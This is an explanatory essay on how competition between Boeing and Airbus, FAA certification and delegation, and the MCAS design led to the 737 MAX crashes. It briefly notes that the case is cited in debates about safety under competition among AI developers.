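# Safety under competitive pressure in aerospace, and what the record implies for AI development

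## How airliners are sold and certified

Since 1997, Boeing in the United States and Airbus in Europe have built nearly all of the world's large airliners, making the market a duopoly (one with two major sellers). People have long argued about whether a manufacturer that sees orders going to its rival will accept a thinner safety margin to catch up or stay level. The safety margin is the spare strength, redundancy, testing or training that keeps an error or a fault from becoming an accident.

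Critics most often cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing launched in 2011 in response to the Airbus A320neo. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people aboard. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an eighteen-month investigation. The case now also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, where some observers fear that similar competition among a handful of companies to build the most capable systems will lead them to skimp on safety.

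Competitive pressure is the prospect of losing orders, time or standing to a rival. It is easily confused with production pressure, which is pressure to meet delivery rates and dates and can affect even a firm with no rival.

### Why only two makers remain

Entering the airliner market is expensive. Boeing put the cost of developing a new wide-body jet (one with two aisles) at over $10 billion, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997), the ruling on Boeing's purchase of its American competitor McDonnell Douglas. A maker spends that money years before it delivers any aircraft, and then usually loses more on the early ones because workers are slow at a job that is new to them.

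Engineers describe the improvement with a learning curve. On the "20 percent curve" long familiar in aircraft manufacturing, the labour needed to build each aircraft falls by a fifth every time cumulative output doubles. Aircraft number *n* therefore takes about *n*^(−0.32) times the labour of the first. The hundredth takes about 23 percent as much labour as the first, and the thousandth about 11 percent. A maker needs a long production run to bring labour per aircraft down to these levels, and the market has room for few long runs.

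Some makers never break even. Benkard (2004), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, found that Lockheed sold the L-1011 TriStar, a 1970s wide-body, below average variable cost (the cost of building each aircraft, excluding development) for essentially its whole fourteen-year run. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on these sales, on top of another $2.5 billion in development. Benkard's model suggests that selling at a loss was less foolish than it looks, because Lockheed always had a reasonable chance of later success and each sale moved it further down the learning curve.

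Airlines also tend to stay with aircraft they already fly. Pilots can move between closely related models with little retraining, and mechanics can use the same spare parts. The European Commission found that these savings could lead an airline to choose an aircraft even when a competing one was cheaper, and every airline that answered its questions stressed the importance of its existing fleet in that choice. At the time, Boeing aircraft made up around 60 percent of the large western-built airliners in service, while Airbus had about 14 percent more than 25 years after it started.

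McDonnell Douglas's share of the value of undelivered orders had meanwhile fallen from about 19 percent in 1988 to about 6 percent in 1996, and that December the company agreed to sell itself to Boeing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition authority, cleared the merger in July 1997 after its staff had interviewed more than forty airlines. The agency concluded that McDonnell Douglas no longer mattered as a competitor, in part because its airliners did not share cockpit designs or engine types and so could not offer airlines the usual savings on training and parts. In a separate statement, one commissioner wanted to pursue the matter further and pointed out that the Douglas airliner division had taken 4 percent of industry orders in 1996 and still held a backlog worth $7 billion. The European Commission judged that Boeing was already dominant but also let the merger go ahead,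 and Airbus became Boeing's only competitor.

### What one lost customer costs

A few airlines matter far more to manufacturers than the rest. The FTC described "launch" customers as airlines with enough prestige, and large enough orders, to be the first buyer of a new aircraft. Boeing's exclusive contracts with American Airlines and two other carriers worried the agency because all three could be launch customers. In November 1996 American agreed to buy only Boeing jets until 2018, with 103 firm orders and rights to purchase 527 more.

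The European Commission's decision contains an estimate of 14,400 deliveries by all makers over the twenty years from 1997, which is 720 a year. A maker with half the market would deliver 360 a year. For that maker, losing a customer like American would mean losing

630 ÷ 360 = 1.75 years of sales.

Delta's exclusive deal, signed four months later, covered another 644 aircraft, including options. A maker shut out of both airlines would lose about three and a half years of sales. That estimate overstates the loss of firm orders, since an airline need not use its purchase rights, but it also leaves out the learning curve, the fall in labour costs per aircraft as a maker builds more of them. If one maker wins 600 early orders for a new model and its rival wins 300 for a similar one, the first maker's labour costs per aircraft will end up a fifth lower. Airliners can also stay in service for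 more than twenty years, so a maker that loses an order may wait a long time for another chance.

Losses on this scale explain why a maker would react strongly to a rival's new model, but not what it would give up in response. It might cut its price, accept a lower profit, rush its engineers or spend less on testing. Certification is meant to limit how much rushed engineering and reduced testing can endanger passengers.

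### How a regulator approves an airliner

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft against design standards, which are rules on matters such as structural strength, handling, evacuation and onboard systems. The manufacturer and the agency first settle which version of each rule the new design must meet. Engineers call this list the certification basis.

The next step is failure analysis, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on one acceptable way to do it. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that no such failure would be catastrophic. They then sort the possible failure conditions by how bad their effects would be, and conditions with worse effects have to be rarer.

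| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to perform reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion |
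| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

"Extremely improbable" therefore means about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The number goes back to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

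(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would fly 75 million hours. One condition exactly at the limit would have roughly a 7 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. A hundred such conditions would produce seven or eight occurrences. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target accident rate, and it holds that meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

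Redundancy is the usual way to reach such low values. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, which is well within the limit. A single unit with the same failure rate would exceed the limit by a factor of 10,000, and the ban on catastrophic single failures would rule it out anyway. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if nothing can disable both units together, so the FAA also expects studies of shared causes such as neighbouring equipment and maintenance errors.

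The safety calculation is weakest where it depends on pilots. The FAA does not consider it currently feasible to quantify crew error. It still lets a manufacturer count on the crew to deal with a failure, provided that the response takes no exceptional skill or strength and that the analysis considers what the pilots will know and how quickly they will react. A manufacturer that is too optimistic about reaction time can therefore classify a failure as less severe than it is. Classifying a hazardous condition as major raises its permitted probability a hundredfold, with no change to the hardware. The 2024 guidance replaced a 1988 version that was in force while the 737 MAX went through approval. The new version is partly meant to carry out an instruction from Congress that manufacturers document pilot response times clearly.

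Flight testing starts before the analysis is finished. The manufacturer's pilots fly the aircraft first. FAA pilots, or people acting for the agency, then fly or witness the tests that count towards approval, including deliberate stalls and simulated failures. Once the agency accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate, which is its approval of the design.

The factory needs a separate production approval, which covers the quality system for making each aircraft match the approved design. Every finished aircraft also gets its own airworthiness certificate. After delivery, manufacturers must report certain defects, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair a type of aircraft or to stop flying it. In January 2013, the FAA used one to ground the Boeing 787 in the United States after two battery failures. The worldwide grounding lasted three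 and a half months.

### Derivatives and delegation

A manufacturer can avoid part of this work by changing an aircraft that already has a type certificate. The new version is called a derivative aircraft, and the FAA approves it by amending the old certificate. The agency's Changed Product Rule, first issued in 2000, determines which standards apply. If the change is significant, the parts it affects must in principle meet current rules, but the manufacturer can ask for exceptions where a newer rule would add little to safety or be impractical to meet. Unaffected areas can stay on the older standards. For a simple modification, the engineers may need only to state that the existing failure analysis still holds.

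The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2011 estimate by the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia that a wholly new airliner would cost Boeing around $10 billion and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion. Those figures cover all development costs, so they do not isolate the saving on certification, but much of the saving comes from having less to design and certify. Airlines also benefit because their pilots need less new training.

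Keeping an old design can be good for safety, since its parts have years of service history and the FAA accepts relevant experience as evidence. But a series of changes can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the Changed Product Rule after the 737 MAX crashes. It found that the process was effective for discrete changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors, meaning how pilots respond to what the aircraft does.

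An airliner, whether new or derivative, generates more drawings, analyses and test reports than the FAA's own engineers could check, so the agency has for decades let manufacturers' employees make some of the findings on its behalf. This practice is known as delegation. Under the older arrangement, the FAA authorised individual engineers. In 2005 it set up Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives these powers to a whole company. The company chooses and manages the staff who exercise them. The FAA decides which findings to keep for itself. The company's authorised staff make the rest by examining the evidence and recording whether the design complies, and an FAA office supervises their work.

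These employees often know the design better than any government engineer could. But they are paid by the company that wants the approval, so competitive pressure on a manufacturer can reach some of the people who check its work. In an agency survey that the committee cites, 54 percent of respondents in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service thought the service did not delegate certification work appropriately.

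### The causal claim in four links

The claim that rivalry makes aircraft less safe has four links, and all of them have to hold:

1. A rival makes a move, such as launching a more efficient aircraft.
2. The firm changes a decision because of that move.
3. The changed decision leaves a thinner safety margin.
4. People come to harm that the thicker margin would have prevented.

Official inquiries provide the most direct evidence about decisions. The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. This evidence can show who decided what, which reasons they gave at the time and how a design choice contributed to a crash. But an inquiry cannot show how the programme would have gone without the rival. Most inquiries also begin after a disaster, so firms that faced the same rivalry and kept their safety margins are rarely investigated.

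Comparing cases partly makes up for this. A researcher can look for fierce rivalry without failure, or for similar failures at organisations without rivals, and either would count against a simple version of the claim. But aircraft programmes are few, and they differ in technology, management and regulator as well as in competition.

Statistical studies can cover many firms and years at once. An and Zhao (2019), in *Dynamic Efficiencies of the 1997 Boeing-McDonnell Douglas Merger*, compared aircraft prices before and after the merger. Over the following five years, average prices of medium-sized wide-bodies fell by 23.4 percent at Airbus and 18.4 percent at Boeing, while narrow-body prices rose by 5.6 percent. They attribute the fall to faster learning, after accounting for how long each model had been in production. A similar comparison for safety has much less data to draw on, because every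 sale has a price but very few flights end in a fatal crash. Even a reliable average would not explain why a particular firm made a particular decision.

A formal model can show whether the claim follows from stated assumptions, such as that airlines cannot observe a safety margin before they buy. Some models have also been tested against data. Benkard first estimated costs and demand without assuming that firms behaved as the theory requires, then calculated what profit-seeking manufacturers would do. The calculated prices were close to actual prices, including during the long periods when manufacturers sold below cost. For safety, a model could identify the conditions under which a rival's move would lead a firm to spend less on safety margin. Documents and witnesses would have to show whether those conditions held at Boeing in 2011.

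## How rivalry with Airbus shaped the Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo ("new engine option"), a version of its narrow-body A320 with new engines, and promised airlines up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737 NG, the third generation of a design from the 1960s. Boeing could either put new engines on the 737 or replace it.

Boeing had been looking at replacements since 2005 under the name Project Yellowstone. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees that he did not think the company would re-engine the 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes him as saying that he found it hard to see a business case, that customers struggled to understand why a re-engined aircraft made sense, and that he thought the right answer was probably a new small airliner towards the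 end of the decade. He also said that Boeing had not made a firm decision. The trade publication Leeham News later reported that the company had a re-engined design in reserve.

That spring, according to a New York Times account that the committee follows, American Airlines chief executive Gerard Arpey called his counterpart at Boeing, Jim McNerney. Arpey said American was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, and that Boeing would have to offer something comparable soon to keep the airline's business. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. Its exclusive 1996 contract no longer tied it to Boeing, because Boeing had agreed not to enforce it while seeking European approval for the McDonnell Douglas merger.

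On 20 July American announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft, 130 of them A320neos. It also agreed to take 100 current 737s and 100 re-engined ones, although Boeing had not yet launched the re-engined model. Boeing launched it on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. Albaugh now promised that the re-engined 737 would have the lowest operating costs of any single-aisle airliner.

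Putting new engines on the 737 was cheaper than developing an all-new aircraft, by about $7 billion on Richard Aboulafia's estimate. The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, perhaps two or three years before a new aircraft would have been ready on Albaugh's timetable. The committee concluded that Boeing did not believe it had time to start from scratch.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits close to the ground. When Boeing designed it, passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand, so a low fuselage was convenient. The engines of the 737 NG hang 17 inches above the runway, compared with at least 28 inches on the Boeing 787. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

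The new position changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle of attack tended to pitch the nose up even further. During the wind-up turn, a steep, fast turn that manufacturers must fly for certification, test pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back. FAA rules require that force to change smoothly.

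Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked in four steps:

1. A vane on the side of the nose, the angle-of-attack sensor, measured the angle of the oncoming air.
2. While the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, the flight control computer checked whether this angle was too high.
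3. If it was, the computer tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the large movable surface at the tail, and so pushed the nose down.
4. If the reading stayed high, the computer could do the same again.

A pilot raises the nose by pulling back on the column, which moves the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabilizer. But the stabilizer is more powerful than the elevators, so once it has tilted far enough, pulling back on the column may no longer raise the nose.

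As first designed, MCAS could activate only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load on the aircraft in a hard manoeuvre) exceeded set levels, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone could not have set it off in gentle flight. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees.

Boeing expanded MCAS in March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft. Test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed as well as high speed, so engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. The new version could activate soon after take-off, when an aircraft has little height to lose. On both flights that later crashed, a false reading from a single sensor triggered it.

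Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. The sensors stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. A CNN review of FAA records, which the committee cites, found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had certified an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet.

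The FAA did not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, so MCAS could rely on one sensor only if a false activation would be less serious than catastrophic. Boeing's hazard assessment rated a false activation below the level that would have required a second sensor. That rating depended on how fast pilots would react. Federal guidelines assume about four seconds, and Boeing recorded this as the typical time in its own simulator work. But in November 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and he judged the outcome catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing repeatedly cited this result in an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but never told the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to.

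Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker derived from its 767 airliner. That version takes data from at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and has less power to push the nose down. Pilots can switch it off by pulling back on the column. On the MAX, they had to carry out a separate emergency procedure, which included cutting electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches. The tanker was also based on an older airliner, so updating the 737 did not force Boeing to rely on one sensor.

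### The promise of no simulator training

The FAA grades the extra training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A to Level E. Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete with lectures or a computer course followed by a short test. An airline with hundreds of 737 pilots could then add the MAX without sending them all to a simulator.

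Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, told committee staff that Level B training was a design objective. In May 2013 he had sent senior colleagues a list of fourteen unresolved issues, including how to keep the training to sixteen hours or less of Level B. He named an autopilot change that came with MCAS as one of the risks to that goal.

Cheap training gave airlines choosing between the MAX and the A320neo a reason to stay with Boeing. Boeing had also reportedly agreed to give up $1 million per aircraft if Southwest Airlines, the American launch customer, found that its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have cost it roughly 7 or 8 percent of the profit on an average sale.

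Later in May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. An entry in the company's compliance database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The cost would come from new manuals and training. According to minutes that an employee circulated on 7 June, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name MCAS internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

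Boeing denies that it hid anything. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, its lawyer wrote that employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name over many years and had called it new. The committee accepts much of this and acknowledges that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, that Boeing did give the FAA information about it and that no senior official attended the 2013 meeting. It criticizes what Boeing emphasized. According to the minutes, the description was chosen to avoid extra certification and training, and Boeing's chief executive was still calling MCAS an extension of Speed Trim in written answers after the crashes.

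At eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Boeing was also trying to limit pilot training, and just over three hours later Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and the training material. Boeing argued that the system operated only far outside normal flying conditions, which had been true of the first design. The official did not know about the change and agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Federal prosecutors later brought a criminal case over what Boeing had told the FAA.

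Pilots therefore began flying the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told Congress in 2019 that the company had left MCAS out of the manual to avoid giving pilots more information than they could use. That is a reasonable principle, but it does not match the reasons recorded in the 2013 minutes. The committee found it difficult to say whether Boeing had set out to deceive or had shown poor judgement.

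### What happened to the internal warnings

Several Boeing engineers noticed the weaknesses that later mattered. In February 2013 one of them raised concerns that the MAX lacked synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from other data as a check on the usual instruments. In December 2015 an engineer with delegated FAA authority asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

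The same engineer had a second chance to press the point six months later, on 13 June 2016. A test pilot flying a slow manoeuvre found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabilizer so that the pilot does not have to hold a steady force on the column. The engineer saw from the flight data that the aircraft was oscillating and recommended a closer look, and one of the test pilots logged the problem in Boeing's tracking system.

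The replies were mistaken or complacent. Someone asked what would happen if MCAS received faulty angle-of-attack data, and a colleague answered that it would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. "I don't think this is safety", a colleague replied, except that a pilot might fight the system and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position over time. This is close to what happened on both accident flights.

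Boeing later told the committee that technical experts and pilots had considered whether a faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and had decided against a redesign because they believed crews could handle it with well-understood techniques. Teal, who approved the expanded MCAS as chief engineer, did not know at the time that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

These exchanges are among the best evidence of how the flaw survived, but they contain little about competition. The quoted replies concern pilot technique and software logic, and nobody in them mentions Airbus, the schedule or the cost of a redesign. Certification was only nine months away in June 2016, so people may plausibly have been reluctant to reopen the design. But an engineer under no pressure could also have misunderstood how MCAS dealt with bad data.

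### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was a used part that a Florida repair shop had rebuilt, and it gave false readings. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them to use the two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The aircraft landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

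The following morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than twenty times. The crew had no third pilot to help, no record of what had worked the day before and no mention of MCAS in their manuals. They also faced a confusing set of other alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

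The Indonesian investigators published their final report a year later and listed nine contributing factors. World of Aviation, which reprinted extracts, notes that a contributing factor in this kind of report is an action, omission, event or condition whose removal would have helped to prevent the accident or make it less severe, so the list does not divide up the blame. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the report as concluding that Boeing set off the sequence of events but that other factors were also necessary. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) describes a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (DW, 2019) gives a similar account.

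The maintenance failings were serious. The mechanic supplied photographs that he said documented the sensor repair, but investigators found that they showed another aircraft. The FAA later revoked the Florida shop's certificate. The pilots, however, were experienced. The captain had flown more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200.

On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, took off from Addis Ababa. Its left angle-of-attack sensor soon began to give false readings, although the aircraft had no known technical faults. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

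The official account of this accident is more contentious. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) almost four years after the crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the bureau blamed Boeing alone and concluded that repeated MCAS inputs, triggered by one faulty sensor, had put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive.

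American investigators objected to what the report left out. The US National Transportation Safety Board took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau failed to include them (NTSB, 2022). It later raised concerns about several of the findings and repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). The French investigators, whose help the Ethiopian authorities had requested, published their own criticism in the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023).

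Neither agency was trying to clear Boeing. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had contributed even more to the accident than the mistakes in design and certification. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but only 103 on the MAX, and had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator. The first officer had 207 hours on 737s and had held a commercial licence for about three months.

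The possibility that a better crew might have saved flight 302 does not show that Boeing's safety margin was adequate. Airlines all over the world fly the 737, and a design that is safe only with quick, experienced pilots has less room for error than one that is safe with ordinary pilots. The crew's performance also cannot be fully separated from Boeing's decisions, because the company's push for Level B training affected what pilots knew. The flight before Lion Air 610 survived because a third person in the cockpit diagnosed the problem. Simulator training on a runaway MCAS might have prepared two pilots to do the same, though nobody can be sure it would have saved either aircraft.

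### How much can be blamed on Airbus

Of the four links in the claim that rivalry makes aircraft less safe, the rival's move and most of the harm are easy to establish here. Both accidents began with one faulty sensor, and an MCAS that checked two sensors against each other, or that activated only once, would very probably have prevented them. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to do both and recommended simulator training for MAX pilots.

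The evidence that Airbus changed Boeing's decision is also good. Boeing's head of airliners argued against a re-engined 737 in January 2011 but launched one in August, just after a loyal Boeing customer ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. He had left himself room to change his mind, and Boeing might eventually have re-engined the 737 anyway, but it seems much less likely that it would have done so that summer without the A320neo.

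The link between the decision to re-engine the 737 and the thinner safety margin is weaker. The new engines created the handling problem that led to MCAS, but they did not determine how many sensors MCAS used or how often it could activate, as the KC-46 shows. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design without a comparable disaster. A new aircraft would not necessarily have been safer. The 787 was new, and US accident investigators who examined its battery failures found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. The House committee later found similar problems with the MAX.

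Competition probably contributed to Boeing telling pilots so little about MCAS. Boeing had promised airlines that the MAX would be cheap to adopt, and employees wrote that they wanted to avoid extra training. Airlines would have wanted cheap training even if Boeing had been a monopolist, but they could not have threatened to buy from Airbus if they did not get it. The effect of competition on the single-sensor design is less clear and remains a matter of inference.

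Other explanations involve pressure from within the company. The economist William Lazonick, whose work the committee cites, calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019 and another $17.4 billion on dividends. The total is more than eight times the roughly $7 billion Boeing saved by not developing a new aircraft. Lazonick suggested that these payments may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis.

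The payouts make it hard to argue that Airbus had left Boeing unable to afford a second sensor or more simulator work. But they do not explain why Boeing chose a derivative, since it made that choice in 2011 and the payments in Lazonick's figures began in 2013. They also do not show that any manager rejected a particular safety measure to pay for a buyback. Boeing was short of time in 2011, though not of money, and the time pressure did come from Airbus.

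Many current and former employees blame a change in culture instead. They told the committee that after the merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, schedules and costs gradually came to matter more than engineering. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". This could explain why Boeing's engineers got such poor answers to good questions. But it is hard to test against the competitive explanation, because the merger that brought in the new managers also left Boeing with a single rival. Both explanations could also be true, since a company that already put cost first might respond more recklessly to a rival.

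The 787 programme added to the strain on Boeing. By January 2015 the company had lost more than $26 billion building 787s, on top of what it had spent developing them, and it needed the MAX to make money. Some of the urgency around the MAX would therefore have existed even if the A320neo had sold badly.

### Objections to the House report

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report for two Democratic chairmen, and in places it reads like a prosecution. Its account of competitive pressure relies heavily on journalism. The New York Times is its source for the telephone call from American Airlines and for the statement that Boeing faced "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus. The report lists that statement under production pressures, although the statement is about competition.

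A sceptic could add that Boeing was hardly desperate by the time the MAX was certified. The plane had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers and was the fastest-selling aircraft in Boeing's history. The intense pressure of summer 2011 may have had little to do with an engineer's reply to an email in June 2016.

Much of the case holds despite these objections. Even without the telephone call, the evidence includes American's public order for 260 Airbus aircraft, its commitment to a 737 that Boeing had not launched, and Boeing's announcement a month later. The evidence about training comes from company emails, a compliance database and an interview with the chief engineer, so it does not depend on the politics of the people who collected it. The international panel that reviewed the certification and the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA had not received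 complete information about MCAS.

The large order book shows that Boeing was winning customers back, but Boeing had won them with an aircraft that was supposed to need little new training, and breaking that promise would have been expensive. The order book does not show whether anyone kept MCAS on a single sensor for the sake of those sales. The findings the committee quotes from outside reviews concern the design and what Boeing disclosed about it, and they do not trace either to competition with Airbus.

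## How the 737 MAX was approved and kept flying

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX on 30 June 2012, and the FAA granted it on 8 March 2017. At any point in those years, the agency could have restored much of the missing safety margin by requiring simulator training or a second sensor for MCAS. It did neither, mainly because its staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. But ignorance cannot fully explain the FAA's inaction, because the agency also let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, when it knew much more.

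The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most useful technical account of the approval. The review's panel of American and foreign experts spent two weeks examining compliance documents held by Boeing.

### A sensor that had not changed

With its application Boeing sent the FAA a list of 201 significant changes from the 737 NG. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts 94 changes to aircraft systems among them, including 13 to the flight controls. MCAS appeared only briefly, as part of a software update. Three weeks later the FAA ruled that the new aircraft was a "significant product level change". Under the Changed Product Rule, the MAX therefore had to meet the standards in force in 2012 unless Boeing could justify an exception. (By December 2019, after both crashes, an FAA web page was describing the same changes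 as minor.)

A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if a change is "substantial", which is a higher bar than "significant". The panel found that nobody at the FAA had doubted that the MAX could qualify as a derivative, and that the agency and Boeing had both followed the rules in treating it as one. But the FAA's guidance on substantial changes was mostly about large structural alterations, and did not count new software or a new task for the pilots as substantial. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when a design from 1967 had become too old to take in newer safety features.

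The rule had another gap directly relevant to the crashes. It required engineers to examine each change and everything the change affected. They therefore had to examine MCAS, but they did not have to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, because these were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not alter how they worked. Yet MCAS depended on those sensors, so a false reading now had a new and much more dangerous effect. The panel recommended that engineers also examine the parts of the aircraft that affect a change.

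Even without such a rule, a Boeing engineer asked about the problem in December 2015. But Boeing's paperwork made it harder to see, because the company presented its changes to the FAA one at a time and did several of its failure analyses on individual systems instead of the whole aircraft. Some Boeing engineers described their work to the panel as meeting each requirement, without much sense of why it existed.

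### The exception on crew alerts

Most airliners certified since 1982 have a central display of faults, which Boeing calls the Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS). The display helps pilots see which problem to deal with first when several things go wrong at once. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one.

In June 2012 a Boeing employee gave a presentation on the risk that the FAA would require EICAS on the MAX. Many of the aircraft's alerts were new or revised, and the existing 737 system would not meet the current rule. The House committee quotes the employee's warning that full compliance would mean "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and a significant training burden for airlines that already flew 737s.

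Boeing asked for an exception to some requirements for cockpit alerts, arguing that compliance was impractical, and the FAA eventually agreed. The MAX therefore did not have to get the pilots' attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, or prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. FAA staff had noted in February 2014 that they might disagree with some of Boeing's reasoning. They recorded that one of Boeing's main reasons for staying on older standards was to keep the cockpit similar to those of other 737s.

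Boeing's costs were a direct factor in the approval, because the rule allowed the FAA to consider them. Competition with Airbus also made the newer alerting standard more expensive for Boeing to accept, since the company had promised airlines cheap training. But a manufacturer without a rival would also have worried about cost and schedule.

EICAS would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down. The committee thinks it might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits, which seems plausible given how many alarms the Lion Air pilots faced, but no one can know whether it would have saved them.

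The MAX had exceptions to about 40 rules, including the alerting rule. The panel described certification as the result of a negotiation between the manufacturer and the FAA, and found that they had not consistently recorded what they agreed. For instance, the official data sheet for the MAX implied that the whole aircraft met a newer rule on designing equipment for pilots to use, but Boeing had applied that rule only in part.

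### What each FAA office knew

Several parts of the FAA shared responsibility for MCAS. The Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office handled engineering approvals and supervised the Boeing employees to whom the agency had delegated work. The Aircraft Evaluation Group was supposed to judge Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to failures. The FAA also formed a Flight Standardization Board to decide how much training pilots would need.

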